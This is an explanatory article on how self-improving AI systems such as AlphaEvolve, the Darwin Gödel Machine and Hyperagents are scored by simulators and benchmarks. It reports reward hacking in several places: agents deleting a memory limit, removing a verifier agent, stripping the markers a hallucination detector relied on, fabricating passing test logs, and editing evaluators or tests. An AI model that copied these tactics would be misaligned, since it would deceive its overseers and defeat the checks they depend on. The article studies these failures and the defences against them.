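Every simulator leaves something out. For example, some network simulators ignore congestion, which lets them simulate thousands of chips quickly but makes data transfers look faster than they are.

Leaving something out of a simulator does no harm if it affects all the candidates equally. Suppose design A takes 90 milliseconds in a simulator without congestion, and design B takes 100. If real congestion adds 20 milliseconds to both, A is still faster. But if A sends much more data, congestion might add 30 milliseconds to A and only 5 to B, and B would be faster, at 105 milliseconds to A's 120. A would still be faster on a quiet network, so the same omission can matter for one workload and not for another.

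If the simulator does not penalise sending data, an improvement loop will tend to favour designs that send a lot of it. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in systems like AlphaEvolve, which select candidates directly by score.

They also tested whether language models can identify when an omission matters. They took a simulator of the servers that run language models and altered one of its calculations, for instance by ignoring that transfers share a network connection. Then they built 29 pairs of problems. In each pair, the altered simulator ranked the same design first for two different workloads, but the original simulator did so for only one. A model that always accepted the altered simulator's ranking would therefore get half of the answers right.

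Each of 13 models attempted every pair three times. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of its 87 attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65, but the other 11 models managed fewer than half. In about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the fault, the model still chose the wrong design, sometimes by rejecting a design that was best despite the fault. The original simulator determined which answers counted as correct, so the results don't show how well these models would predict the behaviour of real hardware. The results do suggest that most models would be unreliable as a safeguard against simulator errors.

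A simulator can also model the machines accurately but use jobs that differ from those the scheduler will handle. Google's test on recent workloads reduced this risk at the time of the rollout, but workloads keep changing. Replaying old jobs assumes that people would have submitted the same jobs under the new rule, but they might submit more if the rule frees up capacity.

### Simulator-scored research at Berkeley

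A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried the same approach on many other computer systems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, describe 11 tasks, most of which they gave to OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They usually used a simulator because it can be far faster than the real system, whose code is often too long for a language model to read at once. Each search cost at most $20, and most took a few hours. Four of the tasks were:

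| Task | What the evaluator measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Run a job on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any time | Cost on recorded patterns of availability, with every deadline met | 7% higher savings on average than the best published policy |
| Spread the parts of a language model over many GPUs | Evenness of the load, and time needed to rearrange it | Equally even, and 5 times faster than a leading lab's private code |
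| Reorder a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work | Share of work reused, and time spent reordering | Similar reuse, 3 times faster |
| Order a known batch of database transactions | Total time, if every operation takes one unit | 34% shorter than with the best published method for transactions that arrive one by one |

The exact size of these gains is uncertain. The paper's own overview gives a twofold speed-up for the GPU task and a 20% improvement for the transactions. The transaction result also depends on a strong simplification. Some operations in a real database take much longer than others, so the saving there could be larger or smaller than 34%.

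The best published policy for using cheap cloud machines has to take any that is available once a job falls behind schedule. If the machines keep disappearing, the job spends much of its time restarting. The policy that the search evolved tracks how stable the supply has been and, while there is still enough time before the deadline, waits for a machine that is likely to last.

To reduce overfitting on this task, Cheng and colleagues used only 30% of the recorded patterns during the search and reported results on the full set. If the full set includes that 30%, as their wording suggests, the final figure is only partly a held-out result. They also found that a policy evolved on a single availability pattern did worse on unseen patterns.

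The amount of feedback also matters. In a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied what the language model could read about each candidate's results on the same task. Costs fell by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a breakdown of every case. The researchers conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting. This is plausible, but the standard deviation between repeated runs in their main experiments ranged from about 0.5% to 5% of the cost, so some of the difference between 13.0% and 10.2% may be chance.

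### Choosing the score and closing loopholes

When an evaluator combines several measurements, someone has to choose the weights. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, the score for the table-reordering task was

$$0.5 \times \text{share of work reused} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1+\text{run time}}.$$

Suppose one program reuses 70% of the work and takes 3 seconds, and another reuses 50% and takes 1 second. They score 0.475 and 0.500, so the faster program wins. The follow-up paper used weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which give scores of 0.678 and 0.500, so the first program wins. The Berkeley researchers found such weights hard to choose, and they suggest that future systems could infer them by asking people which of two solutions they prefer.

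A score can also reward the removal of something useful. In another task from the first paper, the evaluator counted the failures of a team of AI agents that write software, including failures to verify their work. In one run, OpenEvolve could change which agents were on the team, and it removed the agent that verified the work. The team then completed 30% of its programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best earlier version.

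The follow-up reports several more cases of reward hacking. On the GPU task, one candidate achieved a very even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the model's parts. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every part. In a task about sending data between clouds, a candidate left out some of the data, which cut costs by 90%. Another candidate, which was supposed to fit models into the memory of a set of GPUs, deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit.

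The last two happened when the language model could rewrite whole files. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with edits to marked sections and keeping constants such as the memory limit outside them. Google did something similar with Borg, where the formula had no control over which machines were eligible. Cheng and colleagues also advise combining several measurements and adding tests designed to expose cheating.

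It is difficult to foresee every loophole. One user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that AlphaEvolve had defined its own list type and changed the meaning of the list's length. An AI critic that reviewed users' experiments before they started caught many common loopholes, but reward hacks still often emerged during the runs.

Randomness in a simulator can also cause false rejects. One network simulator varied the start of each data flow by up to 10 milliseconds, so identical code received different scores. A search program called GEPA, which first compares candidates on a few test cases, rejected 89–97% of proposals on this task. Cheng and colleagues attribute this rejection rate to the noise and recommend taking the median of several evaluations.

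### Repairing a simulator with real measurements

The Berkeley researchers suggest a cascade that runs from a crude cost model through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses results from the real system to improve the simulator.

The goal was a better rule for deciding which pages of data the PostgreSQL database should remove from memory when it needs space. A test on PostgreSQL itself takes over an hour, including about 3 minutes to compile the code, 30 to load the data and 30 to run the queries, so testing hundreds of candidates would take weeks.

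Their first simulator closely copied PostgreSQL's memory manager. It left out information about which queries were currently reading through a table, because PostgreSQL keeps that elsewhere, so the search couldn't discover any rule that predicts which pages those queries will need next. Looser versions of the simulator allowed rules that would be impractical in PostgreSQL, such as examining every page in memory before removing one.

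Cheng and colleagues then set up two loops. The inner loop evolved removal rules in a simulator for 50 rounds. The outer loop put the best rule into PostgreSQL, measured how it performed and used the results to revise the simulator. The outer loop also had access to three existing rules and their measured performance. After five rounds of the outer loop, the simulator included the information about active queries.

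The real measurements also exposed a fault in the score. The simulator had measured only the hit rate, which is how often a requested page was already in memory. But removing a modified page takes longer, because the database must first write it to disk. The final simulator counted 100 microseconds for a read from disk and 200 for removing a modified page.

This can reverse a ranking, making the rule with the lower hit rate faster. Suppose one rule has a hit rate of 90% and removes a modified page on half of its misses, while another has a hit rate of 88% but removes one on only a tenth of its misses. Over 1,000 requests, the total wait is 100 × (100 + 100) = 20,000 microseconds under the first rule and 120 × (100 + 20) = 14,400 microseconds under the second.

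The best evolved rule prefers to remove unmodified pages. On PostgreSQL, its hit rate was up to 19.8% higher than that of the best existing rule, and it moved 11.4% less data to and from disk. Cheng and colleagues measured this on the full set of benchmark queries, including the subset they had used during the search.

The outer loop ranked simulators by how well the rules they produced performed on PostgreSQL, regardless of whether the simulators' predicted times were accurate. This criterion is sensible because a simulator that makes every rule look 20% too fast still ranks the best rule first.

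No simulator was good enough to keep for a second problem, choosing which database indexes to build. Databases estimate the cost of a query before running it, but these estimates were a convenient but misleading score. One existing method cut the estimated cost by 49.7%, compared with 42.6% for another, yet made the queries 8% slower. The estimates were based on every page coming from disk, even when it was already in memory.

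Cheng and colleagues switched to measuring actual query times, and found that these varied more between identical runs than between methods. They got stable results by running each query separately, always in the same order and after a warm-up. This removed the competition for memory that queries face on a busy server, so the score became more repeatable but less realistic. The resulting method reduced query times by up to 6.3% on the benchmark used in the search and by 5.8% on a benchmark the search had never used.

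## The Darwin Gödel Machine: staged coding benchmarks

No existing simulator measures how well an agent programs, so Zhang and colleagues scored each version of their Darwin Gödel Machine by counting how many programming tasks it solved. Each attempt at a SWE-bench task cost about six dollars in language model calls, so they could afford to test most versions on 60 tasks or fewer. Scores from so few tasks are noisy.

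### How a version rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and the Python code that prompts the model and runs its tools. It can edit its own prompts, tools and workflow. Zhang and colleagues gave the first version just two tools, one for running shell commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

They ran the loop for 80 iterations, each of which produced one new version:

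1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive of earlier versions.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the request in its own code. The result is the new version.
4. The new version attempts tasks from a benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

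On SWE-bench, only 51% of the new versions could still edit code. The useful changes were often ones a human engineer might make. For example, after one change the agent could view selected lines and replace a single string instead of rewriting a whole file. It also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

In step 2, o1 also sees the hidden tests that the benchmark uses to grade the failed task. The agent never sees these tests during scoring, but a feature request from o1 could in principle reveal the answers to it. Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment on hallucination, however, one version of the agent disabled part of its own scoring.

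### The archive of past versions

The program that picks parents gives each version in the archive a weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the version solved, and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. If one version solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children, while another solved 30% and has none, their weights are 0.10 and 0.12, so the lower-scoring version is slightly more likely to be chosen.

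This rule lets the search continue from a version that did worse than its parent. Two such versions, from iterations 4 and 56, are ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. When Zhang and colleagues always picked the highest scorer instead, the final agent solved 39.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50.0% under the normal rule. SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), selects versions in roughly this greedy way, though its ranking also takes time and cost into account.

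Both rules depend on the assumption that a version with a better benchmark score is also better at improving itself. The argument for this is that self-modification is also a coding task, so general coding skill should help with both. But a benchmark task requires a specific repair, and a test soon shows whether it worked, whereas a change to the agent may not prove useful or harmful until several generations later.

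### Ten tasks, then 60, then 200

Zhang and colleagues evaluated agents in stages to avoid spending money on weak versions. The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had judged solvable.

| Stage | Tasks so far | Which versions reach it | Cost per version so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 10 | All | About $58 |
| General estimate | 60 | Those that can still edit code | About $350 |
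| Closer estimate | 200 | Those above 40% on the 60 tasks and in the archive's top two | About $1,170 |

The $350 is Zhang and colleagues' own estimate, and the other two costs assume the same price per task. At that price, testing all 80 versions on all 500 tasks would have cost about $233,000. The whole run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

Most of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, including all 10 in the first stage and 153 of the full set of 200. Of the other 47, 25 come from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. A change that helps the agent work with Django could therefore raise its score a lot without helping much on other software.

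The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages. Testing cost much less, about $5 for 60 tasks with the o3-mini model. Each version attempted 10 exercises, and versions that solved more than 40% went on to a set of 50.

### Results and baselines

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
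| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On all 225 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench result was close to that of OpenHands, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. OpenHands was the best open-source, human-designed agent with results that the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

The third row of the table is a baseline for testing whether self-improvement matters. The archive still grows, but the original agent writes all the changes. This baseline reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so searching for better agents accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained. The other 11 points are evidence that improved versions also make better edits. The share of new versions that could still edit code is also evidence of this, at 51% for the full system and 33% for the baseline.

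However, each baseline run cost only about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run. This is probably partly because working versions go on to longer tests, so a method that produces more of them costs more. A fairer comparison would have let each baseline continue until it had cost as much as the full run. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its gains there don't depend on one lucky run.

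### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents on the other benchmark, and with language models that the search had not used for scoring.

| What changed | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, now with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, now with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot agent, now with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
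| Polyglot agent, now with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench agent, now on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, now on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The strongest evidence of general improvement is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, even though its search had never used a Polyglot exercise. The agent evolved on Polyglot itself did only slightly better, at 30.7%.

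The results for the Polyglot agent are much weaker. It gains only about three exercises out of 225 with each of the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the improvements work across models, but differences this small could easily be chance. So could the rise from 20.0% to 24.5%, which is nine tasks out of 200. The Polyglot search scored its versions with o3-mini, so it may have favoured edits that fixed weaknesses the Claude models didn't have.

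### How much of a score is luck?

If a version solves each task with probability $p$, its score on $n$ independent tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When $p$ is 50%, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Errors of this size affect which versions pass each stage. A version with a true rate of 45% would miss the 40% cutoff on 60 tasks about one time in four, while a version with a true rate of 35% would clear it about one time in six. The 10-exercise screen on Polyglot is even less precise. If those exercises are typical, a version with a true rate of 38% would fail to solve the required five about two times in three.

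Picking the highest-scoring version also adds the selection bias described earlier, which can be large with only 60 tasks. Suppose all 80 versions have a true solve rate of 50%, and each attempts its own random set of 60 tasks. The highest of the 80 scores would be, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, or about 66%, which is 16 points too high.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, also calculate how many false improvements such a loop would record. If no version is better than any other, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. For a starting agent and 80 new versions, these chances add up to about 4, so a chart of the best score would show about four false improvements on average.

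The real bias is smaller because every version attempts the same tasks. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which favors no version. Suppose every version always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The scores of equally good versions then have a standard deviation of 3.7 points instead of 6.5, and the highest of 80 scores is about 9 points too high.

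Measurements suggest a similar figure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a run-to-run standard deviation of at least 1.5 points across all 500 tasks. On 60 tasks it would be at least 4.3 points, so the best of 80 scores would be too high by 10 points or slightly more.

The third stage of testing also reduces the effect of luck. If luck adds 10 points to a version's score on the first 60 tasks and nothing on the next 140, it adds only 3 points to the score on all 200. Choosing the final version from the top scorers inflates the result a little more. So luck probably explains only a few points of the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench.

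### Rescoring the winner on fresh tasks

Researchers can remove this selection bias by testing the winner on tasks they have never used to choose anything. Its lucky passes on the old tasks don't make it more likely to pass the new ones, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. The starting agent should attempt the same new tasks, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Repeating the old tasks averages out the randomness between runs, but it is less effective because the winner's code may still suit those particular tasks unusually well.

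On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used for selection and 30.7% on all 225, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The 225 include the original 50, so the winner's score on the new exercises was probably a little lower than 30.7%. If it again solved 19 of the original 50, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. Doubling the starting agent's score is still a large improvement, but the score on the selection exercises overstated the gain by roughly half.

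Scores on fresh tasks are unbiased only if researchers don't also use those tasks to choose the agent. If they rescore ten finalists and report the best, they are selecting for luck again. Fresh tasks can also have the same kind of grading fault as old ones. For example, SWE-bench's tests accept some wrong patches.

Many researchers skip this check. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. By their count, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection, and only 22% repeated the whole loop and checked the outcomes independently. An AI system did much of the counting, and the 60% figure is probably too high, since it was 45% in a random sample that people checked.

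Another option is to make the acceptance rule stricter. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a rule called REUSE, which lets an agent keep using the same tasks throughout a search. If the user allows a 5% risk of error, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on tasks of that kind. Chen and colleagues report that up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were false improvements, and that REUSE reduced this to zero in their live experiments.

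### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a version by its descendants

Fresh tasks give a better estimate of how well a version codes, but they don't test the assumption that good coders make good self-improvers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by measuring, in finished searches, how well a version's own score predicted the best score among its descendants.

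The predictions were poor. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction. On Polyglot the correlations were 0.383 and 0.274.

Wang and colleagues propose judging a version by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their metric is the share of all the tests taken by the version and its descendants that ended in a pass:

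| | Own result | Two children's results | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 60 and 16 of 60 | 66 of 180 (37%) |
| Version B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 60 and 33 of 60 | 87 of 180 (48%) |

In this invented example, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as the next parent, since A and B have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B, because B's children did better than B.

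The clade metric's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the calculation to keep the comparison fair. These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.512, only slightly above SICA's 0.444. Each method's correlation also comes from its own search, so the versions being predicted differed between methods.

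Noise may explain part of the low correlations. Even if coding skill and self-improvement skill were identical, a score from 10 or 60 tasks would predict other noisy scores imperfectly. The clade metric would predict better simply because it combines many more tests. Wang and colleagues list this as one of its advantages, but it means their results don't show how much the two skills differ.

### Spending one test at a time

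The Huxley-Gödel Machine also does not use fixed stages. After each test, it either creates a new version or tests an existing one on another task. It creates a version whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of versions so far, where $N$ is the number of tests already run. After 800 tests it will have about 55 versions, averaging fewer than 15 tests each.

The search uses Thompson sampling to decide which version to test next. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then tests the version with the highest draw. A version with few results has a wide range, so it still gets chances. Early in a run, a version that has failed all nine of its tasks would draw higher than one that has solved five of nine only about once in 185 times. The search picks parents the same way, but uses the results of the whole clade. As the budget runs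 out, the draws vary less, and the search concentrates on the versions that look best.

At the end, the machine ranks versions by a chosen percentile of the plausible range instead of by raw score. At the 5th percentile, for example, a version that solved three out of three tasks scores roughly 47%, and one that solved 40 out of 60 scores 56%. This makes it harder for a version to rank first on a few lucky results.

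Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and 800 tests:

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which is well within the noise. The saving in time is much larger, but much of it probably comes from running tests and edits in parallel, so that processors don't wait for each other. The saving doesn't show that the clade metric works, because all the methods had the same number of tests.

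A longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set, the winning agent solved 40.1% of the tasks that don't appear in both sets, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so about 5 of the 8 points gained carried over to unseen tasks. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same language model, a difference of about one task. Wang and colleagues can therefore reasonably say that their agent matches human designs, but not that it beats them.

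### Letting the agent edit its improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can edit its own code but not the instructions o1 follows to diagnose a failure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can therefore change how it looks for improvements. Some hyperagents built a table of past scores that compared recent averages with older ones, and a memory for notes on which changes had helped.

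This freedom didn't help on coding tasks. Over five runs, hyperagents reached a median of 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though they started lower, at 8.4%. The benefit appeared in other fields, where skill at the task has less to do with skill at editing code. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Hyperagents got 71% right on held-out papers, while a version whose meta agent couldn't change stayed at 0%. The starting agent also scored 0%, because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of this gain came from learning the format.

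A higher final score doesn't show that the improvement procedure got better. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score zero. Suppose any procedure would raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8, because the second is easier to improve. If an early procedure works on the first agent and a later one on the second, the later procedure looks far better even though the two are equally good. A swap test solves this by applying both procedures to the same starting agent with the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 had run this test.

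Chen and colleagues objected that *Hyperagents* had moved the task agent to a new field together with the meta agent, so either could have caused the gain. The November 2026 version of the paper separates them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, and gave them 50 iterations to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems:

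| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 iterations. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 64% and those without one 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

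Two other successors changed how the agent makes edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare its own attempts at several tasks, or study how a version from another lineage handled the same task, instead of working from one failed task. With an open-weight Qwen model, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The system in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) predicts the effect of a change before making it. In a typical run on coding tasks, 45% of its new versions solved at least four of the ten screening tasks, compared with 5% for hyperagents.

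In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents still couldn't edit the programs that choose parents and score new versions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these programs fixed to make the experiments more stable and safer, but they also ran a preliminary test in which agents could change how parents are chosen.

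## The hallucination experiment: an agent that disabled its own scoring

A fixed scoring program can still give wrong scores if it relies on records that the agent's own code writes. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, while trying to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had never run. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect invented results.

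### Invented test results

When the agent's language model requests a tool, such as a command that runs the unit tests, the agent's code runs the tool and adds its output to the conversation. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote both the request and the output as ordinary text, and no tool ran. In one case it wrote a log of six Django tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds, then said this speed was expected because the tests only imitated the real database program.

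Sakana AI built the system with the University of British Columbia. The company's article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the invented log stayed in the conversation, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed all the tests.

Sakana AI counts the fake log as reward hacking, but the log couldn't have raised the agent's benchmark score directly, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. The log mainly misled the agent, which then had less reason to keep looking for bugs.

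### How the evaluator detected inventions

For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual score with one that measured how well a version avoided inventing tool results. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each:

- The first point depended on whether the log contained invented tool use.
- The second was available only if the log contained none, and required the model to have used tools in all of its calls.

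The version's score was its average over the three tasks. Without the second point, an agent could have earned full marks by never using or mentioning a tool.

The evaluator used special markers to detect invented tool calls. Whenever a tool ran, the agent's code wrote these markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. The model did not need to write them, so the evaluator counted any marker in the model's own text as an invented tool call. This check would have missed an invented result without a marker.

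Zhang and colleagues argue that three tasks were enough because an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. That is reasonable when the problem is common, but three tasks can't show that it has gone away. An agent that invents results on 10% of tasks would still have a 73% chance of inventing none on all three.

### Version 96 and version 114

The search ran for 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. If only whole points were awarded, it must have scored 2 on two tasks and 1 on the third.

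The changes leading to version 96 first improved the agent's records of tool calls, so that it could better distinguish real calls from invented ones. Later changes tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text when no tool had run. This was a partial improvement, because the model might still invent a test result but the agent would no longer treat it as fact. Deleting text is close to a loophole because the evaluator searched the same text for markers, but Zhang and colleagues judged that version 96 had not hacked the score.

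Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. The second change replaced the marked records with a new format that held the same information without the markers, although the instructions had told the agent not to change them. With no markers to find, the evaluator gave the top score to an agent that hadn't solved the problem.

A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, a common kind of tidying. The edit doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. The search would have favored the change either way, because a version that broke the detector by accident would also have ranked at the top of the 150.

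If the loop had delivered its highest-scoring version, it would have delivered version 114. The researchers caught the problem because the archive stores every change, and this one was only a few lines long. Sakana AI says the problem was easy to detect in this case. The same edit would have been harder to notice inside a large rewrite.

### Why hiding the checker wasn't enough

While modifying itself, the agent couldn't see the functions that checked for hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking, their term for reward hacking, was more frequent when these functions were visible, but don't report how much more.

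Hiding the functions makes it harder to write code that exploits their details. But the agent could still see the code that wrote the markers, and the instruction to leave the markers alone suggested that they mattered.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of hiding tests more systematically. It changed the unit tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these impossible SWE-bench tasks when it could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought pass rates close to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented edits, but some models still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognised a test and gave it a special answer.

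The near-zero rate is partly due to the design, because an agent that can't see an incorrect expected answer will rarely produce it by chance. The experiment therefore shows that hiding tests keeps agents from aiming at particular answers, but it provides little evidence about evaluators that read records the agent can change.

Zhong and colleagues also found that instructions did not reliably prevent cheating. On a set of short programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests, rather than just not to modify them, cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

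### Scores that depend on the agent's own records

The hallucination experiment was flawed because half of the detection system was inside the agent. The agent could not access the checking functions, but they depended on markers written by code that it could edit. The evaluator also treated the absence of markers as a good sign.

One fix would be to give any log without markers a score of zero. The agent needs tools to read and edit files, so a log without markers almost certainly means the recording is broken. But an agent could get around this rule by writing markers for calls that never happened. It would be safer to have the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the commands, keep its own record where the agent can't change it. The evaluator could then compare each result in the agent's log with what actually ran. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a broader version of this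 idea, in which an unmodifiable part of the system evaluates the rest and can halt it.

Changes to record-keeping may be common in self-improving agents. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to examine the code changes in published runs of several systems. The model flagged at least one integrity problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, and 30% of those flagged problems were in code that records versions, results or decisions. The final best agents had an average of 3.5 flagged problems, some of them from the first ten iterations.

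An ordinary logging bug could count toward the 63.1%, so the figure isn't a rate of cheating. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored both the agent's intent and whether a change raised its score. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a change contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag at least one 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits closely resembled the bad ones, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms.

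### Tampering and leakage are separate problems

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get a false score. The agents edit code that trains a machine-learning model, and their workspace also contains the program that evaluates the model. An agent can tamper with the evaluator so that it reports the wrong score, or leak test data into the training so that the model has already seen the answers.

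Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on new data. A tampered evaluator could report 99% without any change to the model. With leakage, the model could memorise the test answers and really score 99% on the test, but still be right only 80% of the time on new data. A clean copy of the evaluator would reveal the tampering but not the leakage, because the model that memorised the answers would still score 99%.

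The benchmark detects tampering by checking whether the evaluator's code has changed and by comparing the reported score with one from a trusted calculation. It detects leakage by logging every file that the training program opens. If the reported and trusted scores differ but there is no other sign of tampering or leakage, it labels the run inconclusive.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks on three tasks, which were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The attacks tried both routes in every run:

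| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trusted evaluator outside the workspace | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow almost directly from the design, since each protection blocks exactly one route. They confirm that both protections work against these attacks and that neither can replace the other. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a similar gap, because hiding the checking functions limited what the agent could read but not what it could write.

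The benchmark also included agents that were asked only to improve the score. They tried to change the evaluator in 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data during training. A trusted evaluator outside the workspace stopped all successful tampering but increased the median running time by about 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the detectors raised no false alarms, and both protections together added only about 2% to the running time.

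The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often agents tamper in general. It pools equal numbers of runs from two types of agent, so one type may always have edited the evaluator while the other never did. Both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were also small and old by 2026 standards. But stronger models tamper with evaluators too. NIST reports that in January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that models often succeeded in raising their scores by modifying tests or scoring code.

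### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving system called AIDE² that separates the two kinds of score more carefully. While working on a task, the agent sees only a public score. A fixed rule keeps a rewrite of the agent only if it raises a private score, which comes from data the agent can't see. Over an eight-day run, the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of 38 tests fell from 55% to 32%. There was no comparison run without the private score, so the separation may not have caused the fall.

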